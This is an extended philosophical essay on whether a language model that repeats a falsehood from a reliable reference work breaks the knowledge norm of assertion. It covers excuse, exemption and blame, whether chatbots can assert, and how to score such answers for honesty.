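# When an AI model repeats a falsehood from a reliable source: the knowledge norm, blame and honesty scoring

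## The knowledge norm and the well-sourced falsehood

A reference work that is almost always right lists 1931 as the year a certain bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1913, but an editor swapped two digits and nobody noticed. Someone asks a language model for the date. The model retrieves the entry and answers, "The bridge opened in 1931."

The answer is false, but the model consulted a good source and repeated what it found there, so it is hard to say what it should have done differently. Whether it went wrong depends on what rule applies to stating things as true. The proposed rule that philosophers have discussed most since the 1990s is the knowledge norm of assertion: one should assert something only if one knows it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the model broke that rule, if the rule applies to it at all. Anyone who scores models for honesty has to decide how to treat such a case.

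### Assertion and its norm

An assertion is a speech act, something a person does in speaking, like promising or ordering. To assert something is to present it as true, usually with a plain declarative sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "There is beer in the fridge", alongside a question, a wish and a command about the same beer. In this debate, a norm is a rule about when an act is permissible. The rule need not be absolute. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all parties accept that a speaker may break a norm of assertion when someone's life is at stake.

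The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* traces the link between asserting and knowing to G. E. Moore, who held that by asserting something one implies that one knows it, and to Peter Unger, who in 1975 used the same idea to explain how people respond to each other's claims. Moore and Unger were describing what a speaker conveys. In "Knowing and Asserting", Williamson (1996) proposed a rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. He compared this rule to the rules of chess. A move is a chess move partly because the rules of chess apply to it, and on his view an utterance is an assertion partly because the knowledge rule applies to it. A speaker who asserts without knowing resembles someone who gives an order without the authority to give it.

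Keith DeRose accepts a version of the norm but holds that the standard for "knowing" shifts with the conversation, so the same claim might meet it over dinner but not in court. The bridge answer still violates this version of the norm, because no one counts as knowing something false in any conversation.

The knowledge norm makes knowledge necessary for proper assertion. Whether knowledge is also sufficient is a separate dispute, and a speaker who knows something still has to consider relevance, tact and discretion.

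### Three arguments for the norm

One argument for the knowledge norm starts from the question "How do you know?", which is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even when the speaker has made no claim about her own knowledge. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, imagines a speaker who remarks that it is raining, admits when asked that she does not know this, and then insists that it is raining, which leaves her listener confused. A listener can also challenge a speaker more harshly by asking "Do you really know that?" or, harsher still, by saying "You don't know that!" These challenges all make sense if assertion requires knowledge, because they question or deny that the speaker has met that requirement. The model in the bridge case can answer "How do you know?" well enough by citing its source. But once somebody produces a newspaper from the opening day in 1913, the model can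 no longer maintain that it knew the date, only that it had good reason to believe the date it gave.

The argument from Moore's paradox concerns sentences of the form "p, but I don't know that p". Such a sentence can be true, since every speaker is unaware of many truths, but it sounds absurd as an assertion. The knowledge norm explains why in a few steps, where Kp means "the speaker knows that p".

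1. Suppose the speaker knows the whole sentence: K(p and not-Kp).
2. Knowing a conjunction involves knowing both parts, so Kp and K(not-Kp).
3. Whatever one knows is true, so K(not-Kp) gives not-Kp.
4. That contradicts Kp, so nobody can know the whole sentence.

If one may assert only what one knows, nobody may ever assert "p, but I don't know that p". A rule that required only truth would permit the sentence whenever it was true. A rule that required only good grounds would not obviously exclude it either, because one can have good grounds both for p and for thinking that one doesn't know p.

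In *Moore perspective-taking*, van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026) ran six experiments with 600 participants on sentences in which a speaker makes a statement and then denies knowing or believing it. Participants rated these sentences above outright contradictions and below ordinary sentences, whether the speaker was a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT. The researchers trace the oddity of these sentences to mindreading, the hearer's tracking of what the speaker thinks. Their results therefore support Moore's observation more directly than they support Williamson's explanation of it.

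The last of the usual arguments for the knowledge norm concerns lotteries. Suppose you hold one ticket in a million. The draw has taken place and your ticket has lost, but the organisers have not announced the result. If you now say "My ticket did not win", your statement is true and was 99.9999 percent probable on your evidence. Many people still find the flat statement out of place, and Williamson's explanation is that merely statistical evidence, however strong, does not give you knowledge. This is the weakest of the arguments. Benton thinks the overall case for the norm is overwhelming, but calls the lottery data "less probative" because some people, including some who defend the norm, hear nothing wrong with the statement.

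If the lottery argument works, a high chance of being right does not by itself entitle a speaker to assert something. Someone who reads a correct date in a good reference work can normally come to know it, presumably because someone checked the date and not just because most entries are correct.

Experiments also support the knowledge norm. In *Evidence and Argument*, Turri describes a study about Mallory, a farmers' market manager whose employee asks her whether avocados have vitamin K. Nearly everyone who read that Mallory knows they do judged that she should say so, compared with almost nobody who read that she does not know. Across the scenarios, changing "does not know" to "knows" multiplied the odds of a "should assert" judgement by nearly 350. The gap remained very large in follow-up versions which stated that Mallory had the belief, or the evidence, but still lacked knowledge. This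 addresses the worry that readers took "does not know" to mean she had no belief or no evidence.

That is good evidence that ordinary speakers tie assertion to knowledge, but weaker evidence about the model in the bridge case. Participants who read that Mallory does not know may well assume she is aware of this. A speaker who is aware that she does not know can easily say so, whereas the model had no sign that anything was wrong.

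Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, accepts these observations but argues that they don't call for a special rule for assertion. He thinks a more general rule is enough: people should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs, meaning beliefs with something wrong with them as attempts to get at the truth. Sincere assertion falls under this rule because it is a way of acting on a belief. He says that most of the debate would continue as a debate about what makes a belief faulty. The bridge puzzle also remains, because we still have to decide whether falsity alone makes a belief faulty or whether good grounds are enough to prevent that.

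### Why good grounds do not satisfy the norm

Knowledge is factive, which means that only truths can be known. If a bridge did not open in 1931, someone can still believe that it did, have excellent evidence for it and feel certain of it, but they cannot know it. Since the knowledge norm requires speakers to assert only what they know, every false assertion breaks it.

That reasoning doesn't depend on the speaker's evidence. Suppose the publisher improves the reference work until one entry in a million is wrong instead of one in a thousand. Far fewer readers will then pick up a falsehood, but each reader who repeats one still breaks the norm. By contrast, a belief is epistemically justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it, and on most views a false belief can be justified.

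Many philosophers object to the knowledge norm because a careful speaker misled by good evidence seems to have done nothing improper. Benton reports that critics take her blamelessness as proof that no norm of assertion can require truth. Defenders reply that she broke the norm but has an excuse, while critics prefer a rival norm that requires only good grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Which Kind of Norm?*, the two camps disagree about these unlucky cases and about how much intuitions about them should count. Another option discussed there, which Neri Marsili defends, is to treat truth as the aim of assertion rather than a rule for it, so that a false assertion fails to achieve its aim but doesn't break a rule.

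### Whether a model's answer is an assertion

All of this applies to the bridge answer only if that answer is an assertion, or close to one. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), discuss an objection from Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that an agent can assert only if the agents it deals with can sanction it for violating the norms of assertion. It is unclear what would count as sanctioning a chatbot. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) starts instead from how people behave. They tell a chatbot "That's not right", treat its admission of a mistake as a correction, and expect it to be consistent and responsive to evidence. People don't treat a thermometer this way. These habits show how people treat a chatbot's outputs, but they don't by themselves show that the outputs are assertions.

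*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) takes a middle position. It allows that even if models cannot assert, some of their outputs may function as proxy assertions when a person or organisation with the standing to authorise or adopt them does so. The 1931 answer might then be the operator's assertion, made through the model.

An evaluator may be able to score a model's output without first settling whether the model is a full participant in the practice of asserting, because the evaluator can compare the output with a standard either way. Blame, however, may require capacities that a model lacks.

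### Flat claims and attributed claims

The puzzle arises only for claims that a model states flatly. A model relays a claim when it takes the claim from a source and states it in its own voice, without attribution. If the model had answered "According to the reference work, the bridge opened in 1931", it would have asserted something true about the reference work without asserting the date itself. Benton's examples of hedging show the difference. It sounds natural to add "but I don't know that she did" to "Amia reportedly went home early", but odd to add it to "Amia went home early".

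Language models can draw a similar boundary when they judge other speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether the speaker made sense. The models accepted the sentence more often when a pupil read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the rest as a comment than when she asserted the whole sentence. The average difference was 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary, coherent sentence, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The reasoning traces suggest that the models recalled a rule about Moore's paradox rather than working out what the speaker must believe, so the result is not evidence that models observe the boundary in their own answers.

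### Six versions of the bridge case

Small changes to the example separate questions that the original combines. In every version, the bridge opened in 1913 and the model states a year without hedging.

| Case | What the model has to go on | Answer | Accurate? | Grounded? | Meets the knowledge norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relay | An entry with the correct year, 1913 | 1913 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
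| Well-sourced falsehood | An entry with 1931 and no sign of error | 1931 | No | Yes | No |
| Ignored warning | The 1931 entry, plus a correction notice in the retrieved text | 1931 | No | In the entry, but not in the text as a whole | No |
| Unsupported falsehood | Nothing; the model invents a year | 1931 | No | No | No |
| Lucky truth | Nothing; the model invents a year | 1913 | Yes | No | No |
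| Deference against the model's own answer | The 1931 entry; without it the model would have answered 1913 | 1931 | No | Yes | No |

Only the true relay meets the norm. The lucky truth fails because an invented date is not knowledge, even when the year is right. This holds even on quite undemanding theories of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, includes Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. Sartwell still excludes the lucky guess, because on his view a guess is not a belief.

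Four of the six cases end in the same words, "The bridge opened in 1931." Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model invented the date or faithfully copied a misprint. Both answers violate the knowledge norm, so the norm alone does not distinguish them. Any difference that matters lies in how the model came to give the answer.

Evaluators have more than one word for what they want from such an answer, and the words come apart here:

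- Honesty is saying what one believes.
- Accuracy is saying what is true.
- Groundedness is saying what the supplied source says.

The split between honesty and accuracy has a counterpart in the philosophy of assertion. Greenberg discusses Bernard Williams's proposal that there are two ways to object to an assertion, by saying that it is untrue or that the speaker does not believe it. The well-sourced falsehood is inaccurate but fully grounded, and it is also honest if the model believes its source.

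The table has no column for that "if" because the column would be hard to fill in. Whether models have beliefs is contested, and a practical test needs some stand-in for belief, such as what the model answers when it has no document. That stand-in can't distinguish a model that the document persuaded from one that copied a year it did not accept. In the deference case, the model answered 1931 but would have answered 1913 without the document, so it looks dishonest by this measure. But a person who reads a good reference work and changes her mind is not lying when she reports the new date.

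### Three possible verdicts

An evaluator might count the well-sourced falsehood as a violation, because the model asserted what it did not know. The model's score then falls as it would for any other false answer, including an invented one. Or the evaluator might call it an excused error, meaning that the model broke the norm but does not deserve blame because its grounds were so good. The third option is to call it a compliant assertion, on the view that the norm requires only good grounds and the mistake is the reference work's.

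None of these verdicts protects the model that was given the correction notice. The notice is what philosophers call a defeater, information that removes or weakens one's grounds for a claim. A model that ignores it no longer has good grounds that could excuse the claim or satisfy a weaker norm.

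## Justification, excuse and exemption

Having an excuse is only one of several ways to break a norm blamelessly, so "excused error" is a more specific verdict than it sounds. The differences are easiest to see with a promise.

Suppose Dana promises to collect a friend from the airport and never arrives. In one version, she stops at a road accident and stays with an injured driver until an ambulance comes. In another, her car breaks down on an empty road with no phone signal, although a mechanic checked it the week before. In a third, she comes down with a fever that afternoon and is delirious by the time the plane lands. Dana breaks her promise in all three versions, but nobody who knew the facts would blame her.

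### Three ways to escape blame

At the accident, Dana's reason to stop outweighed her reason to keep her promise, so breaking it was a justified violation. If she faced the same choice again, knowing everything she knows now, she should stop again.

When the car broke down, she had an excuse for leaving her friend stranded, because she had taken the care that her friend could expect of her. She had no justification, since a stalled engine does not make it a good idea to leave a friend stranded. If she had known for weeks that the engine was failing, the breakdown would not excuse her.

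The fever exempts her because, while delirious, she lacked the capacities that make a person answerable for what she does. The exemption therefore covers everything she did that evening, not only the missed journey.

In 1956, J. L. Austin recognised only two kinds of defence. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad. Someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only partial responsibility, or none. Littlejohn points out in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* that "excuse" then covers everything that removes blame without justifying the act. Austin's own examples range from accidents and slips to mistaken views of the situation, and the fever also counts as an excuse on his scheme. Littlejohn instead uses a scheme he credits to P. F. Strawson (1962), which classes infancy, insanity and delirium separately, as exemptions. On this scheme,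 only someone whose rational capacities are intact can have an excuse.

An example from criminal law shows why the extra category is useful. A woman reasonably but wrongly believes that her abusive partner is about to kill her, and she uses force against him. She may lack a justification, because the threat wasn't real. But she reasoned properly from wrong information, and Littlejohn says it would be degrading to make her argue that she was like an infant or a person without working rational capacities.

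Distinguishing exemptions from excuses also undercuts a popular argument that false beliefs based on good evidence are justified. Several epistemologists reason that a person misled by good evidence is nothing like a person who is drugged or brainwashed. Since the drugged person has only an excuse, they conclude that the misled person must have a justification. But if the drugged person is exempt rather than excused, the misled person may still have only an excuse. Likewise, the obvious difference between a model that copies a misprint and one that malfunctions doesn't show that copying the misprint complies with the norm.

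*A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* holds that a person is excused only if she used her rational capacities excellently. Littlejohn's later paper, *A justification for excuses*, sets a more forgiving standard. It borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that people with an excuse have lived up to our expectations. These are expectations about how people ought to behave, not predictions, so you have no excuse for missing dinner just because your friends predicted you would. To meet the expectations, a person has to respond to the considerations that matter, make sensible trade-offs between them and take proper account of risk. The more forgiving standard seems closer to the truth. Littlejohn allows that fear can excuse, and frightened people do not always reason excellently.

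### Two meanings of "justified"

The sentence "The model was justified in saying 1931" can mean that the model had good enough grounds for the claim, which is epistemic justification. It can also mean that the model had an overriding reason to break the knowledge norm, as Dana did at the accident. The first reading is plausible if models can have grounds at all, but the second is false.

The bridge case would have to change considerably to become a justified violation. Suppose a kidnapper will release a hostage only if the speaker says "The bridge opened in 1931." The speaker should then say it even while knowing that the bridge opened in 1913. A justified violation is one that the speaker would still have reason to commit with full knowledge of the facts. In the original case, a speaker who learns the true year no longer has any reason to say 1931.

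"Justified" can mean that the model had good grounds for its answer, or that violating the norm was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Confusing the two leads to a bad argument that is easy to miss: the model had good grounds, so its violation was justified, so nobody should interfere with it and the 1931 answer can stand.

Two cases from Littlejohn show what is wrong with the conclusion. Agnes uses force against someone who is attacking her. Bertrand, with similar information and a similar state of mind, uses force against a harmless person who looks like an attacker. Bertrand may deserve no blame, but a bystander who knows the facts should help Agnes and stop Bertrand. Similarly, a bystander who knows the date of the bridge should correct the model, whereas a bystander at the accident should not drag Dana away to the airport.

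Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. The lack of an outweighing reason for giving the false answer doesn't show how good the model's grounds were. But an evaluator might infer from it that the model wasn't justified in giving that answer, and then treat the model like one that made the year up.

Some philosophers would reject even the epistemic reading. Littlejohn holds that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge, so a reader who picks up the misprint has a rational belief but not a justified one. His opponent Stewart Cohen treats "rational" and "justified" as near synonyms. They disagree partly about what these words mean, but Littlejohn also has an argument that doesn't depend on that. If a rule tells you to do something whenever a certain condition holds, you can have strong but misleading evidence about whether it holds, even when the condition concerns your own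 beliefs or feelings. You can therefore reason well and still break the rule.

That is a good argument that excuses will be needed whatever the norm of assertion is. Even if the norm requires only good grounds, a speaker could be wrong, through no fault of her own, about how good her grounds are. But the argument doesn't show that the norm requires knowledge. Littlejohn accepts that this needs a separate argument, and suggests that his critics would do better to attack the knowledge norm than the idea of excusing people who break it.

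### Could a model have an excuse?

Dana's stalled car and the model's misprint look alike. Each did what one could reasonably ask and got a bad result. But there is an argument that the model cannot have an excuse, however well it handled its source:

1. Only an agent whom others could in principle blame for an act can have an excuse for it.
2. Others can blame an agent only if it has the capacities that responsibility requires.
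3. Current language models lack those capacities.
4. So current language models cannot have excuses.

If the argument succeeds, "excused error" is the wrong term for the model's answer, and the model is at most exempt.

Premise 1 holds on the Strawsonian scheme and fails on Austin's, where infants have excuses too. The distinction between excuse and exemption matters to an evaluator, though Littlejohn concedes that drawing it seems to make no substantive difference. An exemption does not depend on how well the agent handled the case at hand. Dana with her fever is exempt whether she forgot the airport or threw her car keys in the river. If a model is exempt when it copies a misprint, it is equally exempt when it ignores a correction notice or invents a year. One could still call all of these "excused" in Austin's broad sense, but the word would then no longer distinguish the model that consulted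 a good source, which was what made the verdict attractive. For human beings, Gardner ranks exemption last, below doing no wrong, doing wrong with justification and doing wrong with an excuse, because the person has to cast doubt on her own responsibility.

Premise 2 is unclear because philosophers have different capacities in mind. Littlejohn means rational capacities, such as the ability to recognise and respond to reasons. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, instead require that we be able to conceive of the agent feeling remorse and being a fitting object of punishment. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. If it drops the 1931 date after reading a correction notice, it has responded to a reason in at least a thin sense, whether or not anything could count as punishing it.

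Most people who write on the ethics of AI accept premise 3. Sparrow and Flenady quote several writers who agree that machines are not moral agents but disagree about why. Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation is that we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face, voice and bearing. A machine has no such expressive body, so they think it could never make sense to say that something resembling a filing cabinet feels remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial, and it has the odd consequence that no discovery about a model's inner workings would bear on whether it could be responsible. But their further argument requires only that machines are not moral agents, so it doesn't depend on this explanation.

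The argument against excuses is therefore fairly strong if responsibility requires the capacity to suffer punishment or feel remorse, but much weaker if it requires only the ability to respond to reasons. The argument also assumes that the model broke the norm of assertion, and several philosophers deny that a model can break it.

### Can anyone sanction a model?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for anything that asserts. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

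A base model, which has only learned to predict text, fails the first requirement. The function of its outputs is to be likely continuations of the text so far. Developers can then tune a model for correctness or groundedness, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that the outputs of such a model may have a descriptive function. They conclude that it still cannot assert, because nobody can sanction it.

Butlin and Viebahn deny that current chatbots can be sanctioned, even though users often complain about models and developers retrain them. Williams and Bayne explain this view in *Chatting with Bots*. To sanction a speaker, an audience has to keep track of its credibility, the speaker has to be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape their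 behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot. They think a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it, and they see little reason to believe that current chatbots meet either condition.

They support this with the example of a thermometer that has a button for users to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints about its accuracy, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, expresses a similar thought. Its author wants people who assert something in public to stake some of their reputation on it, which a thermometer can't do because it has no reputation that it could care about losing.

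The example shows that responding to complaints isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests, since it lacks much else too. Williams and Bayne observe that it cannot defend or explain a reading, does not switch between stating things and pretending, and has no real grasp of what its outputs mean. They think the intuition that it asserts nothing begins to weaken as these abilities are added one by one.

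Williams and Bayne think chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between things that assert and things that don't. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has only a partial grasp of words, other people's minds and the rules for making claims, so it seems arbitrary to insist either that she has asserted something or that she hasn't. Chatbots have different strengths and gaps. They defend and retract claims much as adults do, and experiments on their internal workings have found states that resemble beliefs to some degree. In one experiment, researchers made a model treat false statements as true by shifting its internal activity along a particular direction. Williams and Bayne therefore regard the features of assertion as partly present in chatbots, while critics conclude that chatbots cannot assert.

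Some philosophers reply that speech acts, such as promises, do not come in degrees. Williams and Bayne find this unattractive as an account of how children learn to speak, and they have a point, since babble does not become assertion at a single moment. A harder problem is how norms apply to partial assertions. If the 1931 answer is partly an assertion, it is unclear whether it breaks the knowledge norm, breaks it partly or breaks some simpler norm for beginners. One clue is that when a toddler points at a rhinoceros and says "dinosaur", adults correct her but do not usually blame her.

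A more radical option is to change the theory of assertion to fit the machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever recommend that philosophers abstract away from the human features of assertion until they find a notion that covers machine-learning systems. They list candidate rules, including the knowledge rule, and propose investigating whether a machine could follow each one. But this is a research programme and, as Williams and Bayne object, somebody would still have to work out the new theory and show that it is better than the existing ones.

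### Speakers who don't cooperate

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different argument that AI models cannot assert. On his account, when an assertion goes well, the speaker takes into account what someone wants to know and tries to get things right for that person. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. He argues that speakers need it in order to cooperate, and that passing on knowledge in the way successful assertions do requires the ability to cooperate. If models are incapable of discursive respect, then they cannot assert.

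Almotahari's evidence that models lack this respect for us is that we have no duty to respect them in the same way. You owe a person an apology or an explanation if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab in the middle of its reply. In a joint activity, respect calls for respect in return, since anyone who accepts it without returning it free-rides on the other's efforts. If models respected us in this way, we would therefore have a duty to respect them.

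The inference is open to doubt. Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because disrespect cannot harm them, since a model does not feel small when someone ignores it. But then a system could be reliably disposed to weigh its users' goals and still be owed nothing, because nothing can hurt it. He replies that such a disposition would not be respect, because respect essentially places others under an obligation. That protects the claim that models lack respect, but it makes another part of the argument harder to defend. When someone learns the date of a bridge from a helpful stranger, the stranger's disposition to get the date right seems to explain how they learn it, and it is hard to see why the stranger's capacity for hurt feelings should matter as well.

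Almotahari also limits his conclusion to assertion in the sense of passing on knowledge by giving one's word. He accepts that small children assert things in the everyday sense, even though adults manage them rather than blame them for being uncooperative. He leaves room for people to learn from models in some other way, as they learn from reliable clocks or as animals learn from each other's signals. If that is right, the 1931 answer is more like a wrong reading on a reliable clock than a broken promise.

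*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) gives another reason to think that the model asserted nothing. It treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in which the user pretends that a character is speaking, so the assertion about the bridge would happen only within the pretence. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

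The model is a poor match for someone reading aloud here, because the user asked when the bridge opened and the model gave an unqualified answer. In their tests of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues gave reading its own norm, under which the reader must say what is printed but need not know that it is true. The 1931 answer fully meets that norm, but the comparison would suit a model that displayed the entry or announced that it was quoting.

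### Who answers for machine speech?

If a model cannot be responsible for what it states, perhaps somebody else is. But AI ethicists worry about a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm that no human being controlled closely enough to take the blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a second gap comes with it, which they call the testimony gap.

Sparrow and Flenady rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom a speaker who asserts something commits herself to defending it with reasons and acting in line with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire has not really made this claim, because she has no idea that she should now run. Only agents who can be responsible for their actions can take on such commitments. Since machines are not such agents, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot testify, and that their outputs give us reasons for belief only where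 one or more people accept responsibility for them.

The last part of that conclusion goes too far if it covers reasons of every kind. Tree rings give us a reason to believe that a tree is two hundred years old, even though nobody accepts responsibility for them. If the reply is that the rings are evidence and not testimony, then a model's output might be evidence too, given a good enough record of accuracy. The argument does support the narrower claim that someone who relies on the 1931 answer may have good evidence for the date without having anyone's testimony.

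Philip Nickel proposes that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. He compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. The proposal works best where an organisation has endorsed a system's outputs in advance, as when a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that with a general-purpose chatbot there is usually no one in the father's position. For example, nobody at the company that runs the model had any view about when the bridge opened.

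They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot is a mere mouthpiece, like someone reading out another person's script, the comparison ignores how much the chatbot contributes. If it has latitude to speak on the company's behalf, it makes its own claims about what the company believes, and all the doubts about whether it can assert apply again.

However, someone can be responsible for an error without having asserted it. The editor swapped two digits, and the reference work's publisher failed to catch the mistake. The model's developer trained it to trust retrieved text, and the operator let it state dates without naming a source. These facts don't settle whether any of them was careless, and each may have an excuse. The developer, for example, chose a source that is almost always right. Unlike the model, the developer is clearly an agent who can have an excuse, so "excused error"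 may fit the people behind the answer better than it fits the model.

If the editor, developer, operator and model all have excuses, nobody deserves blame for the 1931 answer. There would be a responsibility gap if someone ought to answer for the error but the division of labour among the four left no one who could. The lack of anyone to blame isn't enough to create a gap, since that is often true of ordinary accidents.

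### Four outcomes for the bridge answer

These disputes leave four possible outcomes, and they treat the copied misprint and the ignored correction notice differently.

| Outcome | What has to be true | Model copies a misprint | Model ignores a correction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | The model lacks something that assertion requires | The knowledge norm does not apply | The knowledge norm does not apply |
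| Exemption | The model asserts but is not answerable for what it does | It breaks the norm without blame | It breaks the norm without blame |
| Excuse | The model asserts and is answerable | It breaks the norm without blame, because it handled its evidence well | It breaks the norm and is open to blame |
| Blame passes to people | A person or company is answerable for the error | The publisher may be to blame, or nobody | The developer or operator may be to blame |

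Blaming people instead of the model is compatible with denying that the model asserts, or with exempting it. Otherwise the outcomes are incompatible, and the choice of theory can rule some of them out. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, for instance, a model that has nothing to lose does not assert, so it cannot be an exempt asserter. A small child can be one, provided that losing credibility is bad for her even though adults do not hold her fully responsible.

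The table also shows why "excused error" is tempting but hard to defend. If one looks only at the model's own status, excuse is the only outcome that distinguishes a model that read its source properly from one that overlooked a warning, but it also requires the most of the model.

### Assessing an answer without blaming anyone

An evaluator may not need the model to be blameworthy, or even to be an agent. Some norms are prescriptive and govern what an agent should do, such as "Keep your promises". Others are evaluative and set a standard for a good thing of some kind. For example, a good kitchen knife is sharp, so a blunt one falls short of the standard even though it can't be blamed or excused.

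Mona Simion, Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen are among the philosophers who have used this distinction to make sense of people with good evidence and false beliefs. Littlejohn counts them among those who see knowledge as a goal of belief but not as a norm that believers must obey. According to Littlejohn, Jonathan Ichikawa thinks that a justified belief can violate the knowledge norm. Littlejohn finds this baffling, since it seems to imply that people shouldn't believe what they justifiably believe. The evaluative reading removes the apparent contradiction, because a careful reader's belief in the misprint can fall short of a good belief without her having done anything she shouldn't have.

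Littlejohn reaches part of the same conclusion by a different argument. He separates assessing a response, such as a belief or an action, from assessing the person who responded. Even the most virtuous person can fail to do what she ought on her best day, so a poor verdict on her response settles nothing about her. But his verdicts on responses still concern what someone ought to have done, which may already assume too much about a model. With an evaluative norm, which assumes less, an evaluator can say that the 1931 answer is defective as an answer to the question, in the way that a blunt knife is defective. Williams and Bayne similarly allow that we may assess chatbots against our norms even if we cannot fully sanction them.

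This seems the right reply to anyone who thinks that honesty scoring has to wait for a theory of machine responsibility. But an evaluator still needs a reason to measure answers against knowledge instead of truth, good grounds or fidelity to a source, just as knives have a standard because people use them to cut. The descriptive functions that Butlin and Viebahn discuss don't settle the choice, since the 1931 answer succeeds if developers tuned the model for groundedness and fails if they tuned it for correctness.

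A system that copies a misprinted year and one that invents a year can give the same answer, so the evaluator also needs a standard for how the system arrived at it. Littlejohn's account of excuses suggests what this standard might include. We expect a person to respond to the considerations that matter and to take proper account of risk. An evaluator can check whether a system gave weight to a reliable source, and whether its answer would have changed if the retrieved text had contained a correction. The evaluator can then record whether the system handled the case well despite the result, as an excuse would show a person did, without deciding whether the model could ever be to blame.

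Scores of this kind still have consequences, because developers use them to choose between models and to train new ones. If a developer trains on a score that penalises the 1931 answer, the next model may learn to check its sources, to say which source a date came from, or to distrust good reference works, whether or not anyone blames the current model.

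## The secondary norms proposed by DeRose and Williamson

Suppose a librarian looks up the bridge in the misprinted reference work and tells a visitor that it opened in 1931. Defenders of the knowledge norm think she broke the norm but has an excuse. They have to explain the excuse by something more general than a wish to save the norm. Otherwise a critic can fairly complain that "excuse" is just a name for counterexamples to the norm.

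### Reasonably believing that one knows

In 2002, Keith DeRose answered by distinguishing two ways an assertion can be proper. It has primary propriety if the speaker knows what she asserts, as the norm requires, and secondary propriety if she reasonably believes that she knows it. The librarian's assertion lacks primary propriety because the date is wrong. But it has secondary propriety, because she read the date in a book that is almost always right and so reasonably believes that she knows it.

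Williamson had given much the same reply in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In his example, someone looks out of a window in winter, sees what looks exactly like snow and says there is snow outside. In fact a film crew has covered the ground with foam. The speaker doesn't know this is snow, but it is reasonable for him to think he knows it, and therefore reasonable for him to say it. People can reasonably break any rule if they have good reason to think they are keeping it. So the fact that an assertion was reasonable is poor evidence that the rule for assertion permits it.

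DeRose's account sorts human speakers sensibly. The librarian could not reasonably believe that she knew the date if she had read a correction notice or made the date up. DeRose wrote little about secondary propriety and did not call it an excuse. Boult (2017), in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, notes that later writers connected the two, while Jennifer Lackey, a critic of secondary propriety, appealed to excuses in arguing against it.

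### Gerken's objection

In 2011 Mikkel Gerken objected that some blameless agents cannot have secondary propriety. He was discussing the rule that one should act only on what one knows, but asserting is a kind of acting, so the objection applies to assertion too. A small child, for example, might see a very realistic fake apple on a table and reach for it. She acts on a false belief, and nobody would criticise her. But if she is too young to have the concept of knowledge, she can't think "I know that there is an apple on the table", so she can't reasonably believe that she complies with the rule. DeRose's account therefore gives no reason to say that she has an excuse, and Gerken suspects that the only remaining reason to say so is to defend the knowledge norm.

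Gerken's evidence about children comes from the false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Young children fail it, and Gerken explains this by saying that they lack the concept of belief. That doesn't establish that they lack the concept of knowledge, which they might acquire earlier. But the objection requires only one agent who can act on a false belief without being able to think about her own knowledge, and if young children don't qualify, some animals probably do.

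A defender of DeRose might require only that the child have good grounds for believing that she knows, whether or not she is able to form that belief. The fake looks just like apples she has recognised before, so she probably has such grounds. Gerken replies that it is then unclear why she deserves an excuse. As Boult explains the reply, we usually excuse people because they did something commendable in unfortunate circumstances, and merely having grounds is not something a person does. For example, suppose a second librarian has read the same entry but says "1931" only because it is her lucky number. She has the same grounds as the careful librarian for thinking that she knows the date, but she didn't use them, so she deserves no credit for her answer.

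The defender might instead class the child as exempt, in Littlejohn's sense. Boult doubts that small children are clear cases of exemption. Even if they are, exempting the child would not distinguish her sensible first reach for the apple from a second reach after she had bitten it and found it was wax.

### What would a model have to believe?

On DeRose's account, the model in the bridge case has secondary propriety only if it reasonably believes that it knows the date. It therefore needs a belief about its own knowledge as well as one about the bridge. A model can produce the sentence "I know that the bridge opened in 1931" more easily than the child can, but this alone is weak evidence that it meets the condition, because it could produce the same sentence after inventing the date.

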